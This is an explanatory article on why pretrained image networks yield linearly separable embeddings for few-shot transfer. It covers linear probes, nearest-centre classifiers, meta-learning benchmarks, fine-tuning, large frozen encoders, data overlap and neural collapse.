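# How pretrained deep networks come to have linearly separable embeddings, and what this means for few-shot transfer

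## What last-layer transfer is and how it is tested

Transfer learning reuses a model trained on one task, usually with plenty of data, for another task with little. A common form in computer vision replaces the network's final layer and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, a network trained to sort photographs into hundreds of everyday categories can help to distinguish five species of fungus, given a handful of labelled pictures of each. The original categories are called source classes, and the new ones are called target classes. In few-shot learning, each target class has only a few labelled examples, often one or five. Replacing only the final layer suits fields where labels are scarce, because it leaves few parameters to fit; *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) applies this method to images of dividing cells.

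### The network and the recipe

A deep image classifier is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer before the last multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights and then applies a simple nonlinear operation, such as setting negative values to zero. The second-to-last layer outputs a vector of p numbers, the embedding of the image. The last layer is linear. For each source class c, it has a weight vector w_c and a constant b_c, and it turns an embedding z into the score w_c·z + b_c. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights of all layers together to lower the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class.

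The embeddings at which two classes get equal scores form a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a straight line in the plane. A linear layer can divide classes only with hyperplanes, and classes that can be divided this way are linearly separable. Alain and Bengio (2016) pointed out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that cross-entropy training directly encourages classes to be separable at the last layer, while any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

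Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, write the classifier as a composition g∘f, where f maps an image to a p-dimensional embedding and g maps the embedding to scores for the l source classes. Each source class has m training examples. Transfer keeps f and discards g.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, pooled all the source classes into one classification problem and trained an ordinary network on it. They then deleted the final layer and froze the rest. For each new task, they passed the labelled images through the frozen network, fitted a new linear classifier to the resulting embeddings, and used it to classify the remaining images. Their main network, a small convolutional model (ResNet-12), has p = 640, so a classifier for five new classes has 5 × 641 = 3,205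 adjustable numbers.

The main alternative is fine-tuning, which continues to train the network's weights on the new examples. With five images in all, this risks overfitting. On a one-shot test, a frozen network trained by Tian and colleagues did better than the published result for a fine-tuned network of the same design.

### Two classifiers for the embedding

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on embeddings while the network that produces them stays frozen. The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio, who fitted one to every layer of a network and compared the probes to thermometers placed at different points. With n labelled examples of each of k target classes, the usual probe solves

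$$\min_{W,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{kn} \mathrm{CE}\big(W f(x_i) + b,\ y_i\big) + R(W,b),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the rows of W are the class weight vectors, and R is a penalty on large weights, usually the sum of their squares. This is regularised logistic regression. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

Ridge regression replaces the cross-entropy with squared error and has a solution in closed form. Stack the kn embeddings as the rows of a matrix X, and let Y have a 1 in the column of each example's class and 0 elsewhere. Leaving out b, the solution that Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*, used is

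$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y = X^\top (X X^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} Y,$$

with the class weight vectors now in the columns of W and λ as the strength of the penalty. The two expressions are equal, but in a task with 25 labelled images and 640 dimensions the left one inverts a 640 × 640 matrix and the right one a 25 × 25 matrix. The right-hand form also makes it plain that every weight vector is a weighted sum of the labelled embeddings, a fact that matters further on.

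The nearest-centre rule needs no fitting beyond an average. It computes the mean embedding of each class and assigns a new image to the closest mean:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_{ci}), \qquad h(x) = \arg\min_c \lVert f(x) - \mu_c \rVert .$$

Assigning an embedding z to the class with the nearest centre μ_c is a form of linear classification, as Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) showed in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. Expanding the squared distance gives ‖z − μ_c‖² = ‖z‖² − 2μ_c·z + ‖μ_c‖². Since ‖z‖² is the same for every class, the closest centre is the one with the highest linear score w_c·z + b_c, where w_c = 2μ_c and b_c = −‖μ_c‖². The boundary between any two classes is the hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects the segment joining their centres.

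The nearest-centre rule is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the class centres. If two classes form long, thin clouds that lie side by side on a slant, this boundary may cut through both clouds, while a tilted one would separate them. A probe can learn the tilt if it has enough examples to reveal the slant. One or two examples per class are usually too few, so the nearest-centre rule loses little accuracy compared with a probe.

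Both classifiers are still commonly used. *RepICL* (2026) proposes a newer few-shot method and uses logistic regression and nearest-centre variants as baselines, fitting them separately to each task's labelled examples. In a larger test, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) fits a penalised linear classifier to 50 images from each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It sets aside a tenth of those images to choose the strength of the penalty, then refits on all 50,000.

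### The k-way n-shot test

The usual test of few-shot learning goes back to *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016). A k-way n-shot task consists of k classes absent from the network's training, n labelled examples of each, and a separate batch of unlabelled images to sort into those k classes. (Vinyals and colleagues called this "N-way k-shot", and many papers still do.) Guessing is 1/k accurate, which is 20% for five classes and 5% for twenty, so scores for different values of k are not comparable.

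The miniImageNet benchmark contains 100 ImageNet classes with 600 small colour images of each. The common split uses 64 classes for pretraining, 16 for choosing settings and 20 for the final test. To build a 5-way 5-shot task, the tester picks five of the 20 test classes at random and draws 20 images from each. The classifier receives five labelled images from each class, and the other 15 are queries. Accuracy is the share of the 75 queries that it classifies correctly.

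Accuracy on one task is a poor measure of a method, because some sets of five classes are much harder than others and some labelled images are unrepresentative. Snell and colleagues therefore averaged accuracy over 600 random tasks on miniImageNet, and Tian and colleagues over 1,000. The usual margin of error is ±1.96σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation of accuracy between tasks and T is the number of tasks. Snell and colleagues reported a margin of 0.78 points in the one-shot test, so σ was almost 10 points.

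*Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that this margin is too narrow for most purposes, because the 600 tasks reuse the same images. One test set of textures has 840 images, but 600 tasks of 100 images each make 60,000 draws from it. The margin then describes what would happen if someone repeated the test on the same images. When Lafargue and colleagues used each image at most once, which allows at most eight tasks, the margin for one logistic-regression probe grew from 0.52 points to 4.50. On a test set of 7.7 million drawings the margin shrank instead, because there were enough images for far more than 600 separate tasks. A gap of a point or two between methods on a small benchmark may therefore not hold for new images. Lafargue and colleagues recommend running both methods on identical tasks and analysing the difference task by task, which removes much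 of the noise because a task that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other.

Galanti and colleagues use "transfer error" to mean the expected error of the nearest-centre rule over random target tasks and random choices of labelled examples. Their theory assumes that the target classes are drawn at random from a large population of classes. A benchmark with 20 test classes is a small sample of any such population, no matter how many tasks are drawn from those 20 classes.

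### Separating the labelled points and classifying new ones

Calling the embeddings of new classes "linearly separable" can mean either that some hyperplane divides the labelled examples correctly, or that the hyperplane found from those few examples also classifies unseen images correctly.

A hyperplane can separate N points in p dimensions under any labelling into two classes, as long as N is at most p + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). If each point z_i has a label y_i of +1 or −1, a separating hyperplane exists whenever the equations w·z_i + b = y_i have a solution. These are N linear equations in p + 1 unknowns, and under these conditions they have a solution for every choice of labels. With several classes, one solves the system once for each class against the rest.

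Fitting a linear classifier to a 5-way 5-shot task in a 640-dimensional embedding gives 25 equations in 641 unknowns, so some classifier always separates the 25 images perfectly, even if their labels are shuffled. Perfect accuracy on the labelled images is therefore no evidence about the embedding. Alain and Bengio similarly warned that a probe with too many inputs can fit random labels, which makes its accuracy uninformative. Separation is guaranteed only up to 641 points, and at 1,282 points a random division into two classes has an even chance of being linearly separable.

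Raw pixels can be enough to separate the labelled pictures and still classify new ones poorly. A miniImageNet picture is a vector of 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 numbers, so hyperplanes in pixel space can easily separate 25 labelled pictures. Vinyals and colleagues classified new pictures by similarity of raw pixels and got 23.0% on 5-way 1-shot tasks and 26.6% with five shots, against 20% for guessing. With one labelled picture per class, their matching rule is itself linear and classifies the labelled pictures without error, so the low 1-shot accuracy comes from failing to generalize to new pictures.

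A good embedding therefore differs from raw pixels in which hyperplane a few examples lead to. In the 5-way 5-shot case, the equations leave a 616-dimensional family of solutions for each class, and the penalty on large weights picks one of them. In the closed-form solution above, each weight vector is a weighted sum of the 25 labelled embeddings, so it lies in their span, which covers at most 25 of the 640 dimensions. The same holds for the nearest-centre rule, whose weight vectors are averages. If two photographs differ mostly in background and lighting, and the embedding preserves those differences, a hyperplane built from the two will sort new images by background and lighting. For few-shot transfer to work, the difference between a few examples of one class and a few of another has to lie mostly along whatever distinguishes the classes in general, which the dimension of the space does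 not guarantee.

### Pretraining with and without labels

In supervised pretraining, every training image has a class label, and the network minimises cross-entropy over the source classes. The miniImageNet split provides 64 classes and 38,400 images, while Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, list supervised networks trained on three to four billion images. A related approach, which they call weakly supervised, uses text that already accompanies the images instead of class labels, for instance by training a network to match images with their captions.

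Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels and constructs a task from the images alone. In SimCLR, a method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, each image in a batch of N yields two altered copies, made by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The network embeds all 2N copies, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps each embedding to a further vector v. For a pair of copies i and j of the same image the loss is

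$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i, v_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(v_i, v_a)/\tau)},$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss falls when the two copies of one image get similar vectors and copies of different images get dissimilar ones. The choice of alterations matters a good deal. Chen and colleagues found that two crops of one image tend to share a colour distribution, which a network can exploit to match them without registering anything about the object, and colour distortion closes that shortcut. After training they discarded the projection head and fitted a linear probe to the embedding beneath it. Other self-supervised methods hide part of an image and train the network to reconstruct the missing pixels, or to predict an embedding of the hidden part. By 2025 Siméoni and colleagues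 had a self-supervised network whose probe accuracy on ImageNet was comparable to that of the best supervised and weakly supervised ones.

### Why successful transfer needs explaining

Neither kind of training uses the target classes. A network trained with cross-entropy could separate its source classes perfectly while mapping two unfamiliar classes to the same point. If the source classes are dogs and trucks, for example, mapping terriers and retrievers to one point does not raise the loss. No later classifier could then tell them apart, because, as Alain and Bengio stress, a layer can lose information about the input but cannot add any. Training encourages this kind of information loss in its late stages, when the last-layer embeddings of each source class tend to shrink towards one point, which is known as neural collapse.

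Yet last-layer embeddings often work nearly as well for new classes as for the training classes. Vinyals and colleagues removed 118 ImageNet classes at random, trained a standard classifier on the rest, and matched images by their last-layer embeddings in 5-way 1-shot tasks. Accuracy was 92.6% on the training classes and 87.6% on the removed ones. When they instead removed all the dog breeds and tested on dogs, accuracy fell to 59.8%, still well above the 41.4% from matching raw pixels. Training on one set of classes thus makes the embeddings useful for other classes too, to a degree that depends on how the two sets are related.

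The success of last-layer transfer is even more surprising when pretraining is self-supervised. The SimCLR loss does not use class labels, so it pushes apart the embeddings of photographs of two different tabby cats, just as it does those of a tabby and a truck. Even so, Tian and colleagues found that embeddings learned without labels worked almost as well for few-shot classification as supervised ones.

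## Benchmark comparisons with methods built for few-shot learning

Ordinary pretraining includes nothing like a few-shot task, so most early work on few-shot classification used meta-learning, which trains the network on thousands of small artificial tasks built from the source classes. Each training step uses, for example, five source classes, with a few labelled images of each and a batch of queries. The method adapts to the labelled images, measures the loss on the queries, and updates the network's weights so that the same kind of adaptation will work better next time. In 2019 and 2020, several groups compared meta-learning with plain pretraining followed by a simple adaptation step, and found that the plain approach worked about as well.

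### Three meta-learning methods

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning, 2017) looks for good starting weights. Let θ stand for all the weights of the network. For an artificial task b with labelled images S_b and queries Q_b, an inner loop takes a few gradient steps on the labelled images. An outer loop then moves the starting weights in the direction that lowers the query loss after those steps. With a single inner step,

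$$\theta_b' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta; S_b), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \sum_b L(\theta_b'; Q_b),$$

where L is the cross-entropy and α and η are step sizes. On a new task, MAML starts from θ and takes a few steps on the labelled images.

Prototypical Networks, the method of Snell and colleagues, have no inner loop. They train the embedding so that the nearest-centre rule works well on the artificial tasks, then apply the same rule to new classes. MetaOptNet (2019) fits a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible margin between classes, to the embeddings of each artificial task. This fit is a convex problem with a differentiable solution, so the gradient of the query loss can pass through it to train the network. Like a linear probe, MetaOptNet puts a linear classifier on the last-layer embedding, but it also trains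 the embedding to suit that classifier.

### Early comparisons with plain pretraining

*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) re-implemented four meta-learning methods and compared them under the same conditions with a baseline of ordinary last-layer transfer from the miniImageNet source classes. Earlier papers had underestimated this baseline, with a published accuracy of 51.0% on 5-way 5-shot tasks. In the new experiments, which used a four-layer network, the baseline reached 54.5% without data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and 62.5% with it, compared with 62.7% for MAML and 64.2% for Prototypical Networks. On one-shot tasks, the baseline still trailed the four methods by two to seven points.

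Replacing the last layer's usual score, w_c·z, with the cosine of the angle between w_c and the embedding z closed most of that gap. The usual score grows with the length of z, while the cosine depends only on direction, so training with it pulls the embeddings of each class closer together in direction. This variant reached 48.2% with one shot and 66.4% with five, close to the best of the four meta-learning methods. In *Dynamic Few-Shot Visual Learning without Forgetting* (2018), embeddings from a cosine classifier had already matched or beaten those of Matching Networks and Prototypical Networks.

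Deeper networks narrowed the differences further, and on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks the baseline overtook some of the meta-learning methods. It did best when the target classes came from another dataset. A ResNet-18 baseline trained on miniImageNet scored 65.6% on 5-shot bird classification, against 62.0% for Prototypical Networks and 51.3% for MAML. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the baseline fitting a new classifier to every task, while the meta-learning methods adjust little or not at all. A follow-up test supports their explanation, since accuracy on the birds rose substantially when they froze the Matching Networks embedding and fitted a new linear classifier to it.

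In *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of pretraining but then fine-tuned the whole network, a wide ResNet, on each task. They built the starting classifier from each class's average output and made 25 passes over the labelled images. On 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, this raised accuracy from 73.3% to 78.2%, about level with MetaOptNet's 78.6%. One-shot accuracy rose less, from 56.2% to 57.7%, well below MetaOptNet's 62.6%. A second version, which also trained the network to make confident predictions on the unlabelled queries, reached 65.7% with one shot. That score is not comparable with the others because this version uses information from the test images, which an ordinary probe does not. It is also slow, taking 20.8 seconds per one-shot task against 0.07 for Prototypical Networks.

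With far more source classes, the benefit of fine-tuning disappeared. Dhillon and colleagues pretrained on 7,491 classes of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and drew test tasks from 13,007 others. On 5-way 5-shot tasks, the starting classifier scored 95.7% without fine-tuning and 95.2% with it. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of the number of source classes l directly by training on random subsets of ImageNet. Average few-shot error fell almost exactly as a power of l (correlation −0.999 on logarithmic axes for cross-entropy training). Adding images per source class helped at first but soon stopped helping.

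### Feature reuse in MAML

If plain pretraining does as well as MAML, perhaps the two learn similar solutions. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, considered two explanations for MAML's success. Its starting weights might be easy to change, so that a few gradient steps in the inner loop reshape the whole network for each task, or they might already compute a useful embedding that those steps barely change.

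Raghu et al. (2020) tested whether MAML works because its inner loop quickly adapts the features to each new task or because the features it starts with are already useful. They trained a four-layer convolutional network with MAML, then let the inner loop update only the final layer at test time. Accuracy on miniImageNet fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one shot and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They also compared each layer's activations before and after the inner loop, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical activations. The score stayed above 0.9 in the convolutional layers but fell below 0.5 in the final layer.

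They then removed the inner loop from all layers but the last during training as well. This version, ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), scored 46.7% and 61.5%. Finally, they discarded the last layer of an ANIL network at test time and classified each query by the cosine similarity between its embedding and those of the labelled examples, which gave 48.0% and 62.2%. On this benchmark, MAML behaves much like a frozen embedding with a simple classifier on top.

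Raghu and colleagues nonetheless found that MAML's training gave a better embedding than plain classification. The same small network, trained as an ordinary classifier of all the source classes, got only 39.7% at one shot and 54.4% at five shots with the cosine comparison, while random weights got 32.9% and 43.2%. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose plain baseline tied with MAML at five shots. Without data augmentation, their baseline scored almost exactly 54.4%, so the training recipe may explain part of the gap. The cosine comparison may explain more of it, since ordinary classifier training doesn't prepare an embedding for it.

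Feature reuse may also work poorly when the new classes are far from the old ones. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, a variant of MAML that adapts the earlier layers and holds the last one fixed (the opposite of ANIL), beats both MAML and ANIL when the test tasks come from a different dataset.

### The comparison by Tian and colleagues

Tian and colleagues argued for plain pretraining using the same network as MetaOptNet, a ResNet-12, which they pretrained for 100 passes over the miniImageNet source classes. Before fitting each logistic regression, they made five altered copies of each labelled image and scaled every embedding to length 1. They repeated this on three other benchmarks. The first, tieredImageNet, is a larger subset of ImageNet in which whole categories of classes go to either training or testing, so the target classes are less like the source classes. The other two, CIFAR-FS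 and FC100, divide up the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, and FC100, like tieredImageNet, separates them by category.

| 5-way accuracy (%), 1-shot / 5-shot | miniImageNet | tieredImageNet | CIFAR-FS | FC100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOptNet | 62.6 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 81.6 | 72.6 / 84.3 | 41.1 / 55.5 |
| Frozen embedding, logistic regression | 62.0 / 79.6 | 69.7 / 84.4 | 71.5 / 86.0 | 42.6 / 59.1 |
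| The same after self-distillation | 64.8 / 82.1 | 71.5 / 86.0 | 73.9 / 86.9 | 44.6 / 60.9 |

Without self-distillation, the two methods perform about equally well on miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS. Plain pretraining has a clearer lead on tieredImageNet and FC100, the two benchmarks that keep related classes in the same split.

Self-distillation trains a second network of the same design on the same images. Half of its loss is the usual cross-entropy with the labels, and the other half penalises differences between its predicted probabilities and those of the first network. Tian and colleagues suggest that the probabilities carry information that a label lacks, such as that a white goat looks more like a brown horse than like an aeroplane. They used two rounds on miniImageNet, since accuracy began to fall after two or three. Self-distillation improved the embedding even for classes that neither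 network had trained on.

Tian and colleagues also tested on Meta-Dataset, a collection of ten image datasets that includes handwritten characters, line drawings, fungi and traffic signs. Its tasks vary in the number of classes and labelled images. A ResNet-18 pretrained on 712 ImageNet classes, with logistic regression on top, averaged 68.0%, against 60.9% for a composite of the best previous results. The composite took the highest score on each dataset among seven earlier methods and three network designs, which made it a stronger baseline than any single method. The probe beat it on nine of the ten datasets, by 13 points on MSCOCO (photographs of everyday scenes) but by less than two on handwritten characters. The exception was Aircraft, where the probe scored 63.1% against 68.7%. The pretraining recipes also differed, so the seven-point average lead does not isolate the effect of leaving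 out meta-learning.

Luo and colleagues compared ResNet-12 networks that had been trained on the same miniImageNet classes by different methods. They fitted logistic regression to 5-way 5-shot tasks from nine Meta-Dataset collections, excluding ImageNet. The network trained as a plain classifier averaged 67.1%, compared with 66.0% for the MetaOptNet network and 64.5% for the Prototypical Networks one. Meta-learning gave no advantage here, though the plain classifier led by at most 2.6 points.

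### Ablations

Tian and colleagues also varied the parts of their method one at a time. Replacing logistic regression with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest labelled image, lowered 5-shot accuracy on miniImageNet from 78.3% to 70.0%. A single neighbour is noisier than a class average, so this drop does not show that simple classifiers do worse in general. When Luo and colleagues compared classifiers on the same embeddings, the nearest-centre rule, which uses class averages, scored 67.0% and logistic regression scored 67.1%.

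Scaling the embeddings to length 1 raised one-shot accuracy from 58.7% to 61.6%, but five-shot accuracy by only one percentage point. After scaling, logistic regression and nearest neighbour did about equally well with one example per class, so the one-shot gap between them came mostly from differences in embedding length. With five examples per class, logistic regression still did better.

"Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification" also tested self-supervised pretraining on the miniImageNet source images, using a larger network, a ResNet-50. Pretraining with labels scored 57.6% on one-shot tasks and 73.8% on 5-shot tasks. Without labels, MoCo, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR, scored 54.2% and 73.0%, and CMC, which treats different colour channels of one image as its two views, scored 56.1% and 73.9%. All three scored well below the smaller ResNet-12, so labelled and unlabelled pretraining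 nearly tied in a setting where neither did especially well.

The multi-head test is the most direct evidence on why plain pretraining works. Tian and colleagues trained a shared embedding with many separate final layers, each distinguishing only the classes in its own small task. One-shot accuracy was 58.5%, compared with 62.0% for a single classifier over all source classes. The single classifier also trains the network to distinguish classes in different tasks, which the separate layers don't. In the small network of Raghu and colleagues, training on many tasks with one shared final layer did far worse, at 26.5%, below the score of random weights.

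The comparison of frozen and fine-tuned networks is the weakest of the set because the two groups pretrained their networks differently. Tian and colleagues got 61.1% accuracy on one-shot tasks with a frozen wide ResNet, while Dhillon and colleagues had reported 57.7% with fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on so few images does harm. But when Dhillon and colleagues tested the same pretrained network with and without fine-tuning, fine-tuning raised accuracy slightly with one shot and by almost five points with five shots.

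### Where fine-tuning wins

Luo and colleagues examined this disagreement by combining many ways of pretraining with eight ways of adapting to a new task. The choice of pretraining hardly affected the ranking of the adaptation methods, and vice versa. Fine-tuning the whole network performed best in almost every case, even with 25 labelled images. It raised average accuracy on Meta-Dataset from 67.1% to 74.9% for the plain ResNet-12 classifier, and from 83.2% to 90.3% for CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million web images with their captions.

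Earlier studies had found otherwise for two reasons. First, they usually set a single learning rate for the pretrained layers and the new classifier, but the pretrained layers need a much smaller one. Second, the benchmarks differ. A miniImageNet task has 5 or 25 labelled images of classes that resemble the source classes, so there is little to gain from changing the embedding. Standard Meta-Dataset tasks average between 88 and 425 labelled images, depending on the dataset, and many differ greatly from ImageNet. Fine-tuning can also make an embedding worse on later images that differ from the labelled ones, and these benchmarks do not test for this.

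Luo and colleagues found that the error of a linear classifier on frozen embeddings fell roughly as a power of the number of shots n, both on other ImageNet classes and on line drawings. They had expected the error to level off quickly, and took its continued fall as a sign that the embeddings stay largely linearly separable for new tasks, even when the pretraining set has only 64 classes.

The same study also compared ImageNet accuracy with few-shot accuracy across 36 supervised networks. On most datasets that differ from ImageNet, few-shot error fell as ImageNet error dropped to about 23%, then rose as ImageNet error dropped further. Among 32 self-supervised networks, few-shot accuracy rose with ImageNet accuracy across the whole range. Higher accuracy on the source classes therefore does not guarantee a better embedding for other classes.

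### Large frozen encoders in 2025 and 2026

Few-shot tests now mostly use encoders from very large pretraining runs. Many of these, including CLIP and SigLIP (a later model also trained to match images with text), can classify without any labelled images. The user embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a terrier" for each class, then assigns each image to the class whose phrase embedding is closest to the image's embedding. This is a linear classifier with the text embeddings as its weight vectors.

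*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) tests current encoders on 11 datasets. Each task includes every class in its dataset (1,000 for ImageNet), so the scores are not comparable with 5-way results. PE-Core-L is a recent image-text encoder, several times larger than the other three in the table. The fine-tuned rows use LoRA, which learns small low-rank changes to the encoder's weights.

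| Mean accuracy over 11 datasets (%) | no images | 1-shot | 4-shot | 16-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, class names only | 65.1 | – | – | – |
| CLIP, linear probe | – | 45.8 | 68.0 | 78.8 |
| CLIP, probe with class names | – | 71.1 | 76.5 | 81.4 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | – | 73.1 | 77.2 | 83.1 |
| DINOv3, linear probe | – | 62.0 | 78.9 | 86.2 |
| SigLIP, probe with class names | – | 78.1 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
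| SigLIP, fine-tuned | – | 79.1 | 81.8 | 85.9 |
| PE-Core-L, class names only | 83.8 | – | – | – |
| PE-Core-L, probe with class names | – | 87.1 | 89.4 | 91.4 |
| PE-Core-L, fine-tuned | – | 88.3 | 88.8 | 91.4 |

With CLIP, the names alone beat a probe on one or two images per class, and the probe pulls ahead at four. Bensaid and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a class name is a noisy observation of the class centre. The best estimate of the centre is then

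$$\hat{\mu}_c = \frac{n\,\bar{x}_c + \kappa\, t_c}{n + \kappa},$$

where x̄_c is the average of the n labelled embeddings, t_c is the embedding of the name, and κ is the variance of the image embeddings around their class centre divided by the variance of the name embeddings around the same point. A name counts as κ extra images, and its weight shrinks as n grows. On validation data, the best κ was 4 for CLIP and SigLIP and 8 for PE-Core. Their probe uses the name in the same way, as an additional training example and as the point towards which the penalty pulls the weights.

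DINOv3, the self-supervised network of Siméoni and colleagues, is tested here without a text encoder. It does poorly with one shot but overtakes the CLIP results by four shots. In linear probing with no limit on shots, Siméoni and colleagues report similar averages over 12 small datasets: 93.0% for their largest DINOv3 model, 93.7% for a large SigLIP, and 93.9% for AM-RADIOv2.5, which was trained to imitate several other encoders. DINOv3 is ahead of SigLIP on bird species (92.4% against 90.3%) and behind it on scenes (81.1% against 85.1%).

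Fine-tuning beats the frozen probe on CLIP by 0.7 to 2.0 points at every number of shots, probably because CLIP's image embeddings are weaker and leave more room for improvement. On PE-Core-L it does better only with one shot, and on the smaller PE-Core it does worse with two or more. Bensaid and colleagues ran eight earlier few-shot methods on the same PE-Core-L embeddings. At 16 shots these scored between 88.6% and 91.0%, against 91.4% for the probe. The choice of embedding still matters more than the method on top of it, as Tian and colleagues found six years earlier. Once the embeddings were stored, fitting the probe took about 0.1 seconds per dataset, while fine-tuning took about 45 minutes.

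### Overlap between pretraining data and test classes

The 20 test classes in miniImageNet are new to a network trained only on the benchmark's training classes, but they may not be new to an encoder pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images. The pretraining set may contain the test images themselves or other images of the same classes.

Copies of test images are fairly rare in pretraining data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports a search for duplicates between CLIP's pretraining data and 35 test sets. Nine test sets had no duplicates, the median overlap was 2.2%, and the highest was 21.5%. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) examines other common pretraining sets, including ImageNet and the web collection LAION, and finds identical or near-identical test images in all of them.

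It is less clear how much this inflates scores. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises the original CLIP analysis for assuming that the duplicated images are typical of their test sets. Its own check, on a small part of CLIP's training data, suggests that overlap raises accuracy on test sets of naturally varied photographs. By contrast, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), accuracy did not drop significantly when researchers removed every training image that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's own images do, and retrained. This rules out near-copies as the main source of CLIP's accuracy, but the pruned data still contained many ordinary pictures of the tested classes.

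This second kind of overlap matters more for few-shot transfer, and in some cases the developers created it on purpose. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, was pretrained on web images selected for their resemblance to a list of seed datasets. Bensaid and colleagues point out that these seeds include the training images of nine of their 11 benchmarks, including the aircraft, cars, pets and flowers datasets. The developers removed near-duplicates of test images, but the network still trained on a collection enriched with classes that the benchmark treats as new. DINOv3's data came from a similar search, but its developers did not list the seed datasets.

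Web-SSL, the model family in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), offers a partial control because it applies DINO-style training to web images without that selection. Bensaid and colleagues joined SigLIP's embeddings to Web-SSL's and, separately, to DINOv3's. At 16 shots, SigLIP alone scored 85.0%, SigLIP with Web-SSL 86.9%, and SigLIP with DINOv3 88.3%, although the Web-SSL network is larger than DINOv3's. Selection may explain part of the difference, but the training methods also differ, so the comparison cannot show how much.

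### Accuracy and the arrangement of classes

Even on a clean benchmark, accuracy does not show how an embedding arranges the new classes. In the ResNet-50 test by Tian and colleagues, supervised training scored 73.8% at five shots, and MoCo, which uses no class labels, scored 73.0%. Because the two methods train so differently, their similar accuracy may come from quite different arrangements.

Chen and colleagues proposed that good embeddings have little variation within each class, but this explanation fits only some of their own results. The cosine classifier, which reduces that variation, helped on miniImageNet. When the target classes were bird species, however, it scored 62.0%, against 65.6% for the ordinary linear layer. *Meta-Baseline* (2020) reports a related result from training on 800 ImageNet classes, where accuracy on the training classes kept rising through the run while accuracy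 on new classes soon began to fall. Neither result would be expected if tighter source classes were all that mattered, especially since neural collapse tightens the source classes late in training. We can only tell whether the new classes tighten along with the source classes by measuring the embeddings themselves.

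## Measurements of how classes are arranged in the last layer

The best-known measurements of last-layer embeddings concern the source classes. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) recorded the embeddings of image classifiers while training them well past the point where they stopped making mistakes on the training images. After that point, the embeddings kept moving towards the same simple arrangement across the networks and datasets. The paper calls this neural collapse.

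### The four parts of neural collapse

Let μ_c be the average embedding of the training images of source class c, and μ_G the average over all training images. Two matrices describe the spread within the classes and the spread of the class centres:

$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname*{Avg}_{i,c}\,(f(x_{ci})-\mu_c)(f(x_{ci})-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \operatorname*{Avg}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top .$$

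Neural collapse has four parts, each with a measure that falls towards zero during training.

| Part | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Variability collapse | The embeddings of each class shrink towards μ_c | Trace of Σ_W Σ_B†, divided by l |
| Equal spacing | The vectors μ_c − μ_G approach equal lengths and equal angles | Relative variation of the lengths; average gap between the cosine of each pair and −1/(l − 1) |
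| Alignment | The final layer's weight vectors w_c become proportional to μ_c − μ_G | Squared difference between the matrix of weight vectors and the matrix of centres, after scaling both to norm 1 |
| Nearest-centre decisions | The final layer picks the class with the closest centre | Share of test images on which the final layer and the nearest-centre rule disagree |

The dagger denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ_B only in the directions in which the centres differ. The first measure is therefore the spread within classes relative to the spread between them.

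If every pair among l vectors has the same cosine, that cosine can be no lower than −1/(l − 1). At this minimum, three centres form an equilateral triangle around μ_G, and four form a regular tetrahedron. With the 64 source classes of miniImageNet, the cosine would be −0.016, so any two centres would lie almost at right angles. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame.

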